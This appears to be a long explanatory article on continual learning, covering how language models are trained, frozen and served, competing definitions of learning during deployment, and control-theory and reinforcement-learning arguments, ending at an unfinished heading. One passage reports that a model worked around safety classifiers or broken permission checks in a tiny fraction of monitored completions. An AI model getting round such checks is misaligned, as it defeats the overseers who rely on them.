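# Training and deploying a model at the same time, and whether general intelligence requires it

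## How a model is trained, frozen and put into service

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning while it does its work. People and animals learn this way, but most language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, do not. A developer trains the model, stops the training, tests the result and puts it into service. After that, nothing a user does changes the numbers inside it. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes such a model as "trained once, frozen, and shipped". Some researchers think a system that cannot learn while acting cannot be generally intelligent, however much it knows. Others see the freeze as a safeguard and think the danger of AI lies mainly in systems that would go on learning after release. Both views depend on what training changes in a model and what ordinary use leaves unchanged.

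### Weights, the forward pass and the gradient step

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, that use adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training sets them. They hold whatever the model has learned from its training data, from grammar to chemistry. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill a 758-gigabyte file, which can be treated as the model for most purposes.

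To produce a token, which is a word or piece of a word, a computer runs the input through the chain once from beginning to end. This is called a forward pass. The input is a sequence of tokens, and the output is a probability for each of the about 250,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary that it comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next token. A 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes, and none of them changes the weights.

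Training starts with the same forward pass, as Denneman (2024), in *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production*, explains, but then goes further. The computer calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. For a language model the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Next the computer works out the gradient, which records, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Then it moves all the weights the other way:

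new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. For example, suppose a toy network has one weight, *w* = 2, and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 3 and the right answer is 9, but the forward pass gives 6. Using squared error, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18. The network now outputs 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3. The steps have to be small because a large one can overshoot. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step would raise *w* to 5.6 and the loss to about 61.

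Real training does this for billions of weights at once, over large batches of text, with refinements to the formula. The same weights affect many answers, so a step that improves one answer can make others worse. In bad cases the network loses old abilities altogether, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

### From random numbers to a product

The first and by far the most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the usual amount as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, including a good deal of text written by other models. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion more in a stage it calls mid-training,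 which kept the same objective but used more carefully chosen material and much longer documents.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. RLHF Book gives an example in which a base model received the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of such facts might. Turning a base model into an assistant takes further training, and developers call the methods for this post-training.

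One method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects demonstrations of good behaviour, such as questions with well-written answers, and trains the model to predict them token by token. This uses the same gradient step as before on different data.

The other main method is reinforcement learning (RL), where the model generates its own training material. It attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a gradient step makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A simple version of RL subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The gradient step then pushes the probability of the tokens in each attempt up or down, with a strength set by that attempt's number.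 The developer needs a way to recognise a correct fix but doesn't have to supply one.

The order of these stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another fully open family of models, lists data for supervised fine-tuning, then for learning from pairs of better and worse answers, then for RL. The K2 Team started with RL, training five copies of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged their weights into one model and fine-tuned that model to fill the remaining gaps. Post-training took 13.3 days in total, including 4.7 days of RL.

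Throughout training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. To freeze the model, they stop taking gradient steps and choose a checkpoint to ship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the next stage, testing. Unless the document notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. The tests cover dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, misuse, honesty and ordinary usefulness, and outside testers also examined versions of the model. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the one on general sale, has extra safeguards around the model that block certain requests, so the two products can behave differently.

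A model is also in real use before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and during internal deployment the company's own staff use the model for work.

Developers eventually replace a model in service with a newer one. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1, the point where its training data end, and published the system card on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company will not retire the model before September 2027, when the newest facts in its weights will be at least fourteen months old. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are in service at the same time as separate models. Before Anthropic retires a model, it gives customers at least 60 days' notice and recommends a successor. Requests to the old model fail after the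 retirement date. Anthropic says it retires models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available, and commits the company to preserving their weights.

### The context window

A frozen model can still respond to what a user told it ten minutes ago because the software feeds it the whole conversation each time the user sends a message. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the context window as a "working memory", distinct from the training data. The window contains all the text the model can draw on when generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic now puts its limit at up to one million tokens. In a long enough conversation, some of the text has to be dropped or summarized.

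The output of a forward pass therefore depends on the weights and the contents of the window. Use does not change the weights, and a new session begins with a new window, so the model starts every session from the same state. If a user spends an hour on Monday correcting the model's misunderstanding of the company's accounts, the misunderstanding will return in a new session on Tuesday, though the wording may differ because the software picks tokens with some randomness. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on its weights either.

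Many products seem to remember their users. Transformer explains that Claude does this by keeping information from chats in a separate database, which it can consult much as it would an attached file. Updating the database does not change the model's weights.

### Acting during training

During reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts while it is still being trained. In the K2 Team's RL stage, the model works in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), uses a search engine or talks to a simulated user, and the training software updates the weights based on the results. These actions can have consequences outside the training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counts RL runs on the company's strongest models among its riskiest work, because these runs can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

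Freezing a model's weights separates its training from its real use. During RL, the developer picks the tasks and supplies the scoring. After release, the tasks come from people with their own purposes, and often nobody scores the result. A model might find a clever way to search a badly organised archive. During RL, the next gradient step can make the model more likely to use that method again, but if it finds the method while working for a law firm, the firm gets its documents and the weights stay the same.

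### Why developers freeze

One reason to freeze a model is that a test result describes a particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents a method by which released models could keep updating themselves, yet it argues that "loss of certification" limits learning in deployment more than computing time does. After release, a checkpoint accumulates benchmark reports, a review by people paid to attack it, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. These all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in service once those weights change.

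*Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed RL systems, considers the same argument, that a developer can test a fixed system exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release. It rejects the argument because the world changes around a fixed system, which then either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. That is a fair point about stale models, but a language model can't be tested exhaustively anyway. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, there are around 10⁵⁴ possible inputs of ten tokens, so testers can only try a sample, and they miss rare failures. While monitoring staff use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test with 2,000 prompts would find no such cases about four times in five.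 Freezing a model does not make the tests complete, but it does keep the model unchanged, so developers can still study a failure months after someone finds it.

Customers also want this stability. A firm that builds an invoice checker around a model adjusts its instructions until the model handles them properly, and an overnight change in the weights could undo that work. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and configuration behind a given model ID never change, and that updated versions get new IDs. According to the same page, the systems around the model can change, including the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. So fixed weights are necessary for reproducible behaviour but don't quite guarantee it.

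Cost is another reason to freeze the weights. A provider can load one file onto thousands of machines, send any user's request to any of them, and process requests from many users together. If each user had a separately learning copy of the largest K2-Horizon model, a million users would need 758 petabytes of storage for the weights alone. Keeping a shared base and storing only a small add-on per user would require far less. Learning would also add computation, since a gradient step takes roughly three times as much as a forward pass over the same text.

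The cheaper alternative is a single shared model that learns from everybody, but its users could make it worse. According to Transformer, if a model updated on all the feedback it got, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI agents, warns that learning from deployment logs can bring jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) and malicious web content into the training data. In a shared model that learns, a successful jailbreak could carry over to other people's sessions, whereas in a frozen model it ends with the session.

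Sources differ on which of these obstacles keeps models frozen. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the largely static state of current models to catastrophic forgetting, while *In-Cell Learning* points to certification. A training algorithm that prevented forgetting would not remove the other obstacles. The model would still change after it was tested, so its test reports would go out of date, and it would still learn from anyone who used it.

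## What counts as learning during deployment

A frozen model's weights never change, but the system around them can, as when a chatbot adds to its database of past chats. Researchers disagree about whether that is learning. Their disagreement affects the claim that general intelligence requires learning during deployment. If only changes to the weights count, almost no language model can learn while acting, but most current AI products can if changes to stored data count too.

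### A broad definition and a narrow one

Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on AI safety, call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during internal or external deployment. An agent here is a model together with the software that lets it act. A persistent update is a change that results from experience and still affects behaviour after the session ends. If a coding agent works out on Monday that a project's tests only run from a certain folder, and therefore goes straight to that folder on Tuesday, it has undergone a persistent update, regardless of where the information was stored.

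Almost any product with a memory feature meets this definition. Subramani and colleagues therefore separately describe an *effective* continual learner as one that updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently, and avoids catastrophic forgetting. These are all matters of degree. Leaving them out of the basic definition allows it to include updates that make an agent worse. If an agent picks up a bad habit from its users, that is a persistent update, and anyone worried about safety will want to count it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight methods, instead defines continual learning as the problem of "increasing competence as the world changes". That definition suits a benchmark, but it excludes harmful updates.

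The narrow definition counts only changes to the weights. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks, use one formula that covers both definitions:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them, and e for the experience available to learn from. U is the procedure that turns the old state and the experience into the new state, and n counts the updates. In a frozen model θₙ₊₁ = θₙ, so only s can change. The narrow definition requires a change in θ, while the definition that Zhao and colleagues adopt for agents accepts a change in either θ or s.

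The narrow definition comes from the field's early focus on catastrophic forgetting in small networks. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that the older work assumes, without stating it, that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that gradient steps on supplied or previously collected data update them. The older definition therefore doesn't require any learning during deployment. If a laboratory fine-tunes a model on law, then on medicine, and then freezes and ships it, the laboratory has done continual learning in the classical sense, but the product is not a continual learner under Subramani and colleagues' definition. A frozen agent that keeps a notes file meets their definition but not the classical one. Live weight updating, where the weights change while the system stays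 in service, can meet both.

Older lists of requirements were even stricter. The page for the 2018 NeurIPS workshop *Continual Learning* listed fixed model capacity and no direct access to past tasks as requirements, though a system could remember a limited amount of experience. An agent that searches a growing archive of its own transcripts would meet neither requirement.

Some people prefer the narrow definition because they think notes can't substitute for changes to the weights. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, reserves "real" continual learning for weight changes and offers a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because each sentence connects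 concepts it doesn't have and every forward pass has to make sense of them afresh with the same weights, whereas a student's brain changes over weeks of study. A commenter on the post objects that the model can write explanations for itself as it goes, and that the intermediate results it stores while reading them could serve the same function as updated weights. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody had run the experiment.

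*When Memories Get Good* uses "continual learning" in the same narrow sense as Byrnes but argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. So someone can adopt the narrow definition without thinking that frozen models lack something important. Under that definition, the claim that general intelligence requires continual learning rules out every frozen model, however good its notes are, while under the broad one a frozen model with good enough notes might qualify.

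### Where an update can live

Subramani and colleagues name five parts of an agent that can hold an update:

- The weights. A gradient step can change all of them, or only a small add-on that developers train alongside the frozen original.
- The context window. An agent that still has a failed attempt in its window can avoid repeating it. This is in-context learning.
- External memory, such as text notes or stored vectors, which software reads back into the model's input. A note can sit there for months without affecting anything.
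- The program around the model, often called a scaffold or harness. It is ordinary code that calls the model and decides, for example, when to make it plan or check its work.
- Tools. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes code for things it has worked out how to do and keeps the code in a library for later use.

Hou and colleagues describe a trade-off among three of these: the weights, external memory, and the context window. In that order, updates take fewer resources to write and are easier for people to read, but recall is less reliable and there is less room.

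The boundaries between the five are blurry. Hou and colleagues class instruction files as "protocols", meaning rules for how a model interacts with its surroundings, while Subramani and colleagues treat them as memory. MemoryLLM, an experimental system, is harder to classify. Its main network stays fixed, but incoming text updates a pool of memory vectors that the network uses in its internal computation. Hou and colleagues count this pool as part of the model's parameters. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a method for moving context into weights, points out that storing a memory as parameters doesn't settle whether the model has absorbed it or looks it up through a separate interface. A rule that permits "memory" but forbids "weight updates" would not clearly permit or forbid systems like these.

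### How the cases differ

Two updates in the same place can still differ in other ways, such as the delay between an experience and the update it causes. Some experimental models adjust part of themselves while reading a document, with a delay of a few tokens. An agent that writes notes at the end of a task has a delay of one session. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has trained its model on users' sessions and updated it as often as every five hours. If a developer saves user feedback for the next release, the delay is months.

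Updates also differ in how long they last and whom they affect. A note in a personal profile affects one user and lasts until someone deletes it. A change to a shared model's weights affects everyone who uses the model, though later training may overwrite the change. Text updates can also be shared. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, gives the example of several Claude Code agents that share an instruction file while working on the same task.

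The same post distinguishes legible updates from inscrutable ones. Anyone can read a line in a notes file and delete it if it is wrong. But a gradient step may slightly change billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell what the model learned from it.

Systems also differ in how far they can move from the version their developer tested. The post calls updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from that version. Limiting the size of each update only loosely limits the total change. If each nightly update may change at most 0.1% of a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, up to 36.5% of the answers could differ from the tested model's after a year.

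Finally, either people or the agent itself can direct the learning. Zhao and colleagues describe five tiers, each of which includes the abilities of the tiers below it. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and how it stores the result. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself while working on tasks that others set. At the third, it adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields. At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a given research problem, and at the fifth, it also chooses the problems. Zhao and colleagues place current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at the lowest tier, with signs of the second, because people designed the memory system but the agent can choose what to write in it.

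### Related terms

In online learning, a model alternates between making predictions, receiving feedback and updating as data arrive. A spam filter that adjusts after every message learns online. The usual aim is to keep the total error over the stream low, so forgetting last year's scams raises the filter's error only if they come back. Continual learning puts more emphasis on retaining useful knowledge. It also doesn't have to be online, since an agent could collect experience all week and learn from it on Sunday.

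Test-time training takes gradient steps on an objective built from the input the model is processing, such as predicting each next token of a long document that a user has supplied. Whether this is continual learning depends on what happens to the updated weights afterwards. In-place TTT, one of the methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, restores the original weights between inputs, so nothing the model learns from one input carries over to the next.

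Meta-learning trains a system to be a better learner. For example, a developer might look for starting weights that let a model learn a new task in a few gradient steps. The developer can do all of this before release and then freeze the weights, leaving a model that would learn quickly if its weights could still change.

Developers already do periodic retraining when they replace one frozen version of a model with a newer one. This is clearly different from continual learning if they release a new version once a year, but the distinction is much less clear if they release one every night.

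### A mathematical definition

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question through an agent's behaviour rather than its inner workings. Informally, it calls a reinforcement learning problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this precise, the paper has to define what it means to stop learning.

They start with the history *h*, the sequence of actions an agent has taken and observations it has received. An agent λ is any function that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible next action. They then choose a basis, which is a set of agents to compare λ with. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis *generates* λ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly:

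λ(h) = σ(h)(h), for every history h that can occur

For a neural network, the basis could be all the possible settings of its weights, and the learning rule could be gradient descent. Training is then a search through the basis. The agent stops learning if, after some history, it behaves like one member of the basis forever. If no possible history makes it stop, it is a continual learning agent relative to the basis. A problem is a continual reinforcement learning problem if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

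Abel and colleagues' main example is an environment that contains ten versions of a task, with different walls and rewards. The version has a 0.001 chance of switching at each step, so each one lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent can't see which version is active, and each version has its own best policy, so an agent that settles on one policy does badly after the next switch. They tested this with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. One agent always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards the new evidence, while another made smaller and smaller corrections until it stopped. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward.

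Under this definition, a traffic light that alternates between red and green forever is a continual learning agent relative to a basis of "always red" and "always green", though it learns nothing. Because an agent can change forever without learning, the definition is mostly useful for asking whether the *best* agents for a problem keep changing. Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent ever stops changing.

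The choice of basis matters even more. Abel and colleagues show that, except in one special case, choosing a different basis can turn a continual learning problem into an ordinary one. The dispute about notes and weights also depends on the basis. If each member of the basis is a frozen model with one fixed set of notes, a frozen model that keeps revising its notes file moves through the basis for as long as new notes change its behaviour, so it counts as a continual learner. But if the basis includes the model together with its whole note-taking program, the agent is itself a member of the basis, so it never moves and doesn't count as a continual learner.

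Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of continual learning probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that limits on what designers can build restrict the choice in practice. That is reasonable, but it means mathematics alone can't settle whether to use the broad definition or the narrow one, because someone first has to decide which part of the system to treat as fixed.

### Five hard cases

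| Case | Where the update lives | Delay | Whom it reaches | Do the weights change? | Is the update persistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot remembers a user's name | External memory | Up to a session | One user | No | Yes |
| An agent edits its own instruction file | External memory | Up to a session | Everyone using the file | No | Yes |
| A developer retrains a model every night | Weights | Up to a day | All users | Yes | Yes, if the nightly versions count as one system |
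| A site updates its recommender every minute | Weights | About a minute | All users | Yes | Yes |
| A session lasts a year | Context | One token | That session | No | Depends on the meaning of "persistent" |

The chatbot gets the name from a stored profile. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that software inserts this profile into the context window at the start of each conversation. On the broad definition, this makes the chatbot a continual learner, although a phone's contact list also stores names and few people would say that the phone learns. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests testing how well the same agent does with its accumulated memory and with that memory reset. A chatbot with only a name in its profile would greet the user correctly, but would probably do everything else about as well after a reset. Its memory changes while it is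 deployed, but the model isn't training.

The agent that edits its instruction file is closer to what people mean by learning on the job. If it adds a line about where to run the tests, it can do better on every later testing task in the project. The agent chose and wrote the lesson, and everyone who shares the file gets it, even if it is wrong. Subramani and colleagues allow that it can still be continual learning when a person writes the line, but they consider this less effective because human effort is slow and limited. In either case, the model stays frozen, and the system trains only in the loose sense that its instructions improve with experience.

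Whether a model that is retrained every night learns during deployment depends on what counts as "the system." The service that customers use does learn, because Monday's work changes how it behaves on Tuesday, but each checkpoint stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Yesterday's checkpoint can keep answering questions while the next one trains, so training and deployment can overlap in time, but they involve different copies of the weights. Developers can therefore test each new copy before deploying it. Nightly training counts as learning from experience if the data comes from the model's own work, whereas training on the day's newspapers is very frequent periodic retraining.

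A recommender that takes gradient steps on viewers' clicks every minute combines training and deployment more closely than the other four. Both definitions cover it if the changes last. But a video recommender isn't generally intelligent, so updating weights during deployment isn't sufficient for general intelligence, whether or not it is necessary. The recommender may not be an effective continual learner either, because it can adapt quickly without retaining much. For example, it might learn to suggest Christmas films one December and have to learn this again the next.

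The year-long session hasn't ended and the weights are frozen, so no update has outlived the session. Taken literally, the definition of a persistent update excludes everything the agent has learned since January. Subramani and colleagues avoid this by counting an update as persistent if it lasts long enough to be useful, even if the session is later erased. That seems right. Suppose the developer ended the session every night and loaded the same text into a new one every morning. The model would receive the same input and behave the same way, but its learning would now count as external memory. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) calls the boundary between in-context learning and learning in the weights artificial, and notes that changes in the connections between brain cells can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

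A year-long session would also exceed the model's context window. A window of one million tokens, spread over 365 days, allows about 2,740 tokens a day, or roughly 2,000 words, and a busy coding agent can use that up in minutes. Long before the year was over, software would have to summarize the older text or move it to a file. The agent would then depend on its notes, like the agent that edits its own instructions.

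## Why theories of intelligent action combine learning with acting

Training a model first and deploying it afterwards works well if the training data contain what the model will need. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer machines, found decades ago that this approach often fails because some information becomes available only through acting. They came to treat acting and learning as one problem. Some reinforcement learning researchers have since gone further and argue that, in a world like ours, the best possible agent would never stop learning.

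### Dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum set out the theory of dual control in a series of papers that began in 1960. "Dual" refers to two effects an action can have. It can move a system towards or away from a goal, and its result can give the controller information about how the system works. The action that best moves the system towards the goal may provide no such information.

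Suppose someone is operating an unfamiliar crane, and the load hangs 10 metres to the right of its target. Pushing the lever by *u* moves the load *u* metres, but the operator doesn't know whether it moves left or right and thinks the two equally likely. The cost at each step is the square of the remaining distance. After a push of *u*, the load is either 10 + *u* or 10 − *u* metres away, so the expected cost is

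½(10 + *u*)² + ½(10 − *u*)² = 100 + *u*²

This is lowest when *u* is zero. An operator who thinks only about the next step will therefore never touch the lever, and will incur a penalty of 100 at every step, or 1,000 over ten steps. An operator who pushes the lever by 1 has an expected penalty of 101 on the first step, but sees which way the load went and can put it in the right place on the second. The expected total over ten steps is then 101. The first push raises the expected penalty for that step from 100 to 101, so it is worth making only for the information it provides.

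In this example, a push of one centimetre would have worked just as well. But if wind is also moving the load, the operator can't learn much from a tiny push, and a bigger one risks a worse result. Feldbaum proposed choosing each action partly by how much the next measurement would improve later actions. In principle, an engineer can calculate the best choice by working backwards from the final step through all the beliefs the controller might hold at each stage. The number of possible beliefs grows so quickly that this is practical only for small problems, so engineers use approximations for larger ones.

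Dual control explains why an agent should learn while acting, but not why it should keep learning forever. Once the crane operator knows which way the lever works, the operator has nothing more to learn about it.

### Bandits and regret

The multi-armed bandit is about the simplest problem with this trade-off. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and each option pays out with a probability that the agent doesn't know. Trying an option gives evidence about that option only. Researchers measure performance by regret, which is the reward an agent can expect to lose by not choosing the best option every time. If the best option pays μ* on average, then over *T* steps

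regret = *T* × μ* − the agent's expected total reward

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps and must choose at each one between two options, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each wrong choice loses 0.2 on average, and the agent's regret is the sum of these losses. If it tries each option ten times and then stays with the one that gave more rewards (tossing a coin if they tie), it will pick the wrong one about 19% of the time, and its expected regret is about 38. If it tries each option 50 times first, it picks the wrong one only about 2% of the time, and the expected regret falls to about 14. Trying each option 200 times is too cautious, because the trials alone add 40 to the expected regret.

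An agent that doesn't know how far apart the options are can't choose the number of trials so precisely, but it can keep checking both options less and less often. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the regret of any method that does well whatever the odds must eventually grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, and that some methods achieve this rate. The logarithm of a million is only twice the logarithm of a thousand, so an agent using such a method eventually makes very few checks. If the odds never change, it can nearly stop learning and lose almost nothing.

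### When the options swap

Now suppose the two options swap probabilities, so that the agent's preferred option gives a reward with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6. Over the next 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps its old choice receives 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 rewards on average. An agent that switches after 100 steps receives 100 × 0.4 + 900 × 0.6 = 580. The regret is 200 for the first agent and 20 for the second.

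A delay of 100 steps is realistic. A simple rule is to switch if the last 100 tries produced fewer than 50 rewards. After the swap, the old favourite produces about 40 rewards per 100 tries, and the first check that covers only tries made after the swap detects the change about 97% of the time. Before the swap, the same check would cause a mistaken switch about 1.7% of the time.

The gap of 180 rewards depends on the change lasting. If the options swapped every 100 steps, learning at the wrong speed could be worse than not learning. An agent that always took exactly 100 steps to notice each swap would be on the wrong option the whole time and earn 400 rewards per 1,000 steps, while an agent that never switched would earn 500.

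The agent also has to be able to detect the change. In the swap, it can do so because its own rewards fall. But suppose the favourite still gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the rejected option improves from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent will find out only if it keeps trying the rejected option. If it spends 5% of its steps on this and needs 20 tries before it switches, it will switch after 400 steps and still gain about 118 rewards over the 1,000 steps. If nothing has changed, it loses 10 rewards by checking. On these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of such an improvement is above about 8%.

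Finally, the comparison assumes that nobody replaces the fixed agent. If a developer noticed the problem and released a new frozen version after 200 steps, the two versions would together earn 200 × 0.4 + 800 × 0.6 = 560 rewards, nearly as many as the learning agent. Learning during deployment has a large advantage over periodic retraining only if the world changes faster than the developer can respond, or differs from one user to the next.

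### Tracking in a world that doesn't change

An agent can benefit from continuing to learn even in a world that doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) presents cases where this happens. The paper distinguishes algorithms that converge, or settle on one solution, from algorithms that track, or keep adjusting to the current situation. On a small artificial task called the Black and White problem, a tracking algorithm does better than any converging one, although the rules of the task never change.

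A robot in a circular corridor can show how this is possible. The corridor has 100 black panels followed by 100 white ones, and the robot has to forecast the colour of each panel before reaching it, using 0 for black and 1 for white. It can store only one number, the forecast. The best fixed forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every panel. If the robot instead sets the forecast to the colour it has just seen, it is wrong only twice per lap, where the colours meet, and its average squared error is 0.01.

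The corridor stayed the same throughout. Tracking helped because the robot couldn't store a map and because neighbouring panels were usually alike. A robot with enough memory for the whole corridor could learn it in one lap, then stop learning and make no more errors. If someone shuffled the panels, copying the last colour would be wrong about half the time, for an average error of about 0.5, twice that of the fixed forecast.

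Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage for tracking in computer Go using temporal-difference learning, a method that corrects each prediction towards the one that follows it. The explanation is probably similar. The rules of Go are fixed, but a fairly simple formula for judging positions can't fit every position, while a program can keep refitting the formula to positions like the one on the board.

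Their third result concerns how fast to learn. In ordinary training, the developer chooses a learning rate. IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992, gives every weight its own learning rate and adjusts these rates from experience. *Learning to Forget* (2026) writes out the steps for a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. If δ is the target minus the prediction, then for each weight *w* with input *x*,

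β ← β + θ × δ × *x* × *h*

α = exp(β)

*w* ← *w* + α × δ × *x*

Here α is the weight's learning rate, θ is a small constant, and *h* is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. α goes up if the new error pushes the weight in the same direction as the recent changes, and down if it pushes the other way. Suppose α and θ are both 0.1, the input is 1, the weight starts at 0 and the target is 2. The first error is 2, which raises the weight to 0.2. The second error is 1.8, in the same direction, so α rises to about 0.104. If the second error had been −1.8, α would have fallen to about 0.096. Over many steps, weights attached to useful inputs come to adjust quickly, while weights attached to noise hardly move.

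Sutton and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate this way had a dramatic long-term effect on performance in the Black and White problem, but only a small effect in a comparable converging problem. This makes sense because a converging algorithm needs a good learning rate only until it reaches the answer, while a tracking algorithm keeps using it.

### The big world hypothesis

More memory could have solved the problem of the robot in the corridor. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think that for many problems no amount of memory will be enough, a view they call the big world hypothesis. Javed presented an early version in a talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). In that version, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed and Sutton published the argument as a paper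 in 2024. It fits a longer research programme at Alberta, where *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) had already set the goal of building long-lived agents that deal with a "vastly more complex world".

The first premise, that the world is much bigger than any agent in it, is hard to dispute. The world includes billions of other people, and an agent's results often depend on what they think. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*, Sutton says that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic". *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI agents, gives a more basic reason. An agent is part of the world, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent.

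However, the size of the world matters only if the agent needs the detail. A pocket calculator is tiny compared with the universe and still adds correctly. So the argument also needs the premise that the best policy is too complicated for the agent to represent, which is plausible for running a company or looking after a patient but false for arithmetic. Javed claimed this in a talk only for "many problems", which seems right, but it means the hypothesis can't show that every valuable ability depends on continual learning.

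The gap might close as computers become more powerful. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that handle new tasks without further training, discusses why Javed and Sutton think it won't. One reason is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so its problem grows with its capacity. This is the weakest part of the argument. A sharper camera gives a delivery robot more data to process, but it doesn't make the right house harder to find.

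The thesis contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is true, a good enough learned simulator might closely approximate the process that generates the real world, and an agent trained in it could handle the real world immediately. If Javed and Sutton are right, the agent can't fit the world's dynamics into its weights and has to keep choosing what to retain and what to forget. Both hypotheses could be partly right, since models might converge on physics and grammar but still have no information about a colleague who joined the company yesterday.

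Tracking helps only if the near future resembles the recent past, as the shuffled corridor showed. That is often true for a person or a robot. For example, an accountant who spends all of March on tax returns benefits from having tax rules fresh in mind. It is much less true for a single language model that answers unrelated questions from thousands of customers at once, because the model's situation is closer to the shuffled corridor. A provider could restore the advantage by keeping each customer's learning separate, but separate copies of the weights would be expensive.

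Given these premises, an agent does best by fitting its limited capacity to its current situation and refitting it as the situation changes. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes measuring success by the agent's average error over an infinite future, under a limit on capacity. A good start does not lower this average by itself. If an agent makes no errors for its first 10,000 steps and then has an error of 0.25 at every step forever, its long-run average is 0.25.

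### An attempt at a proof

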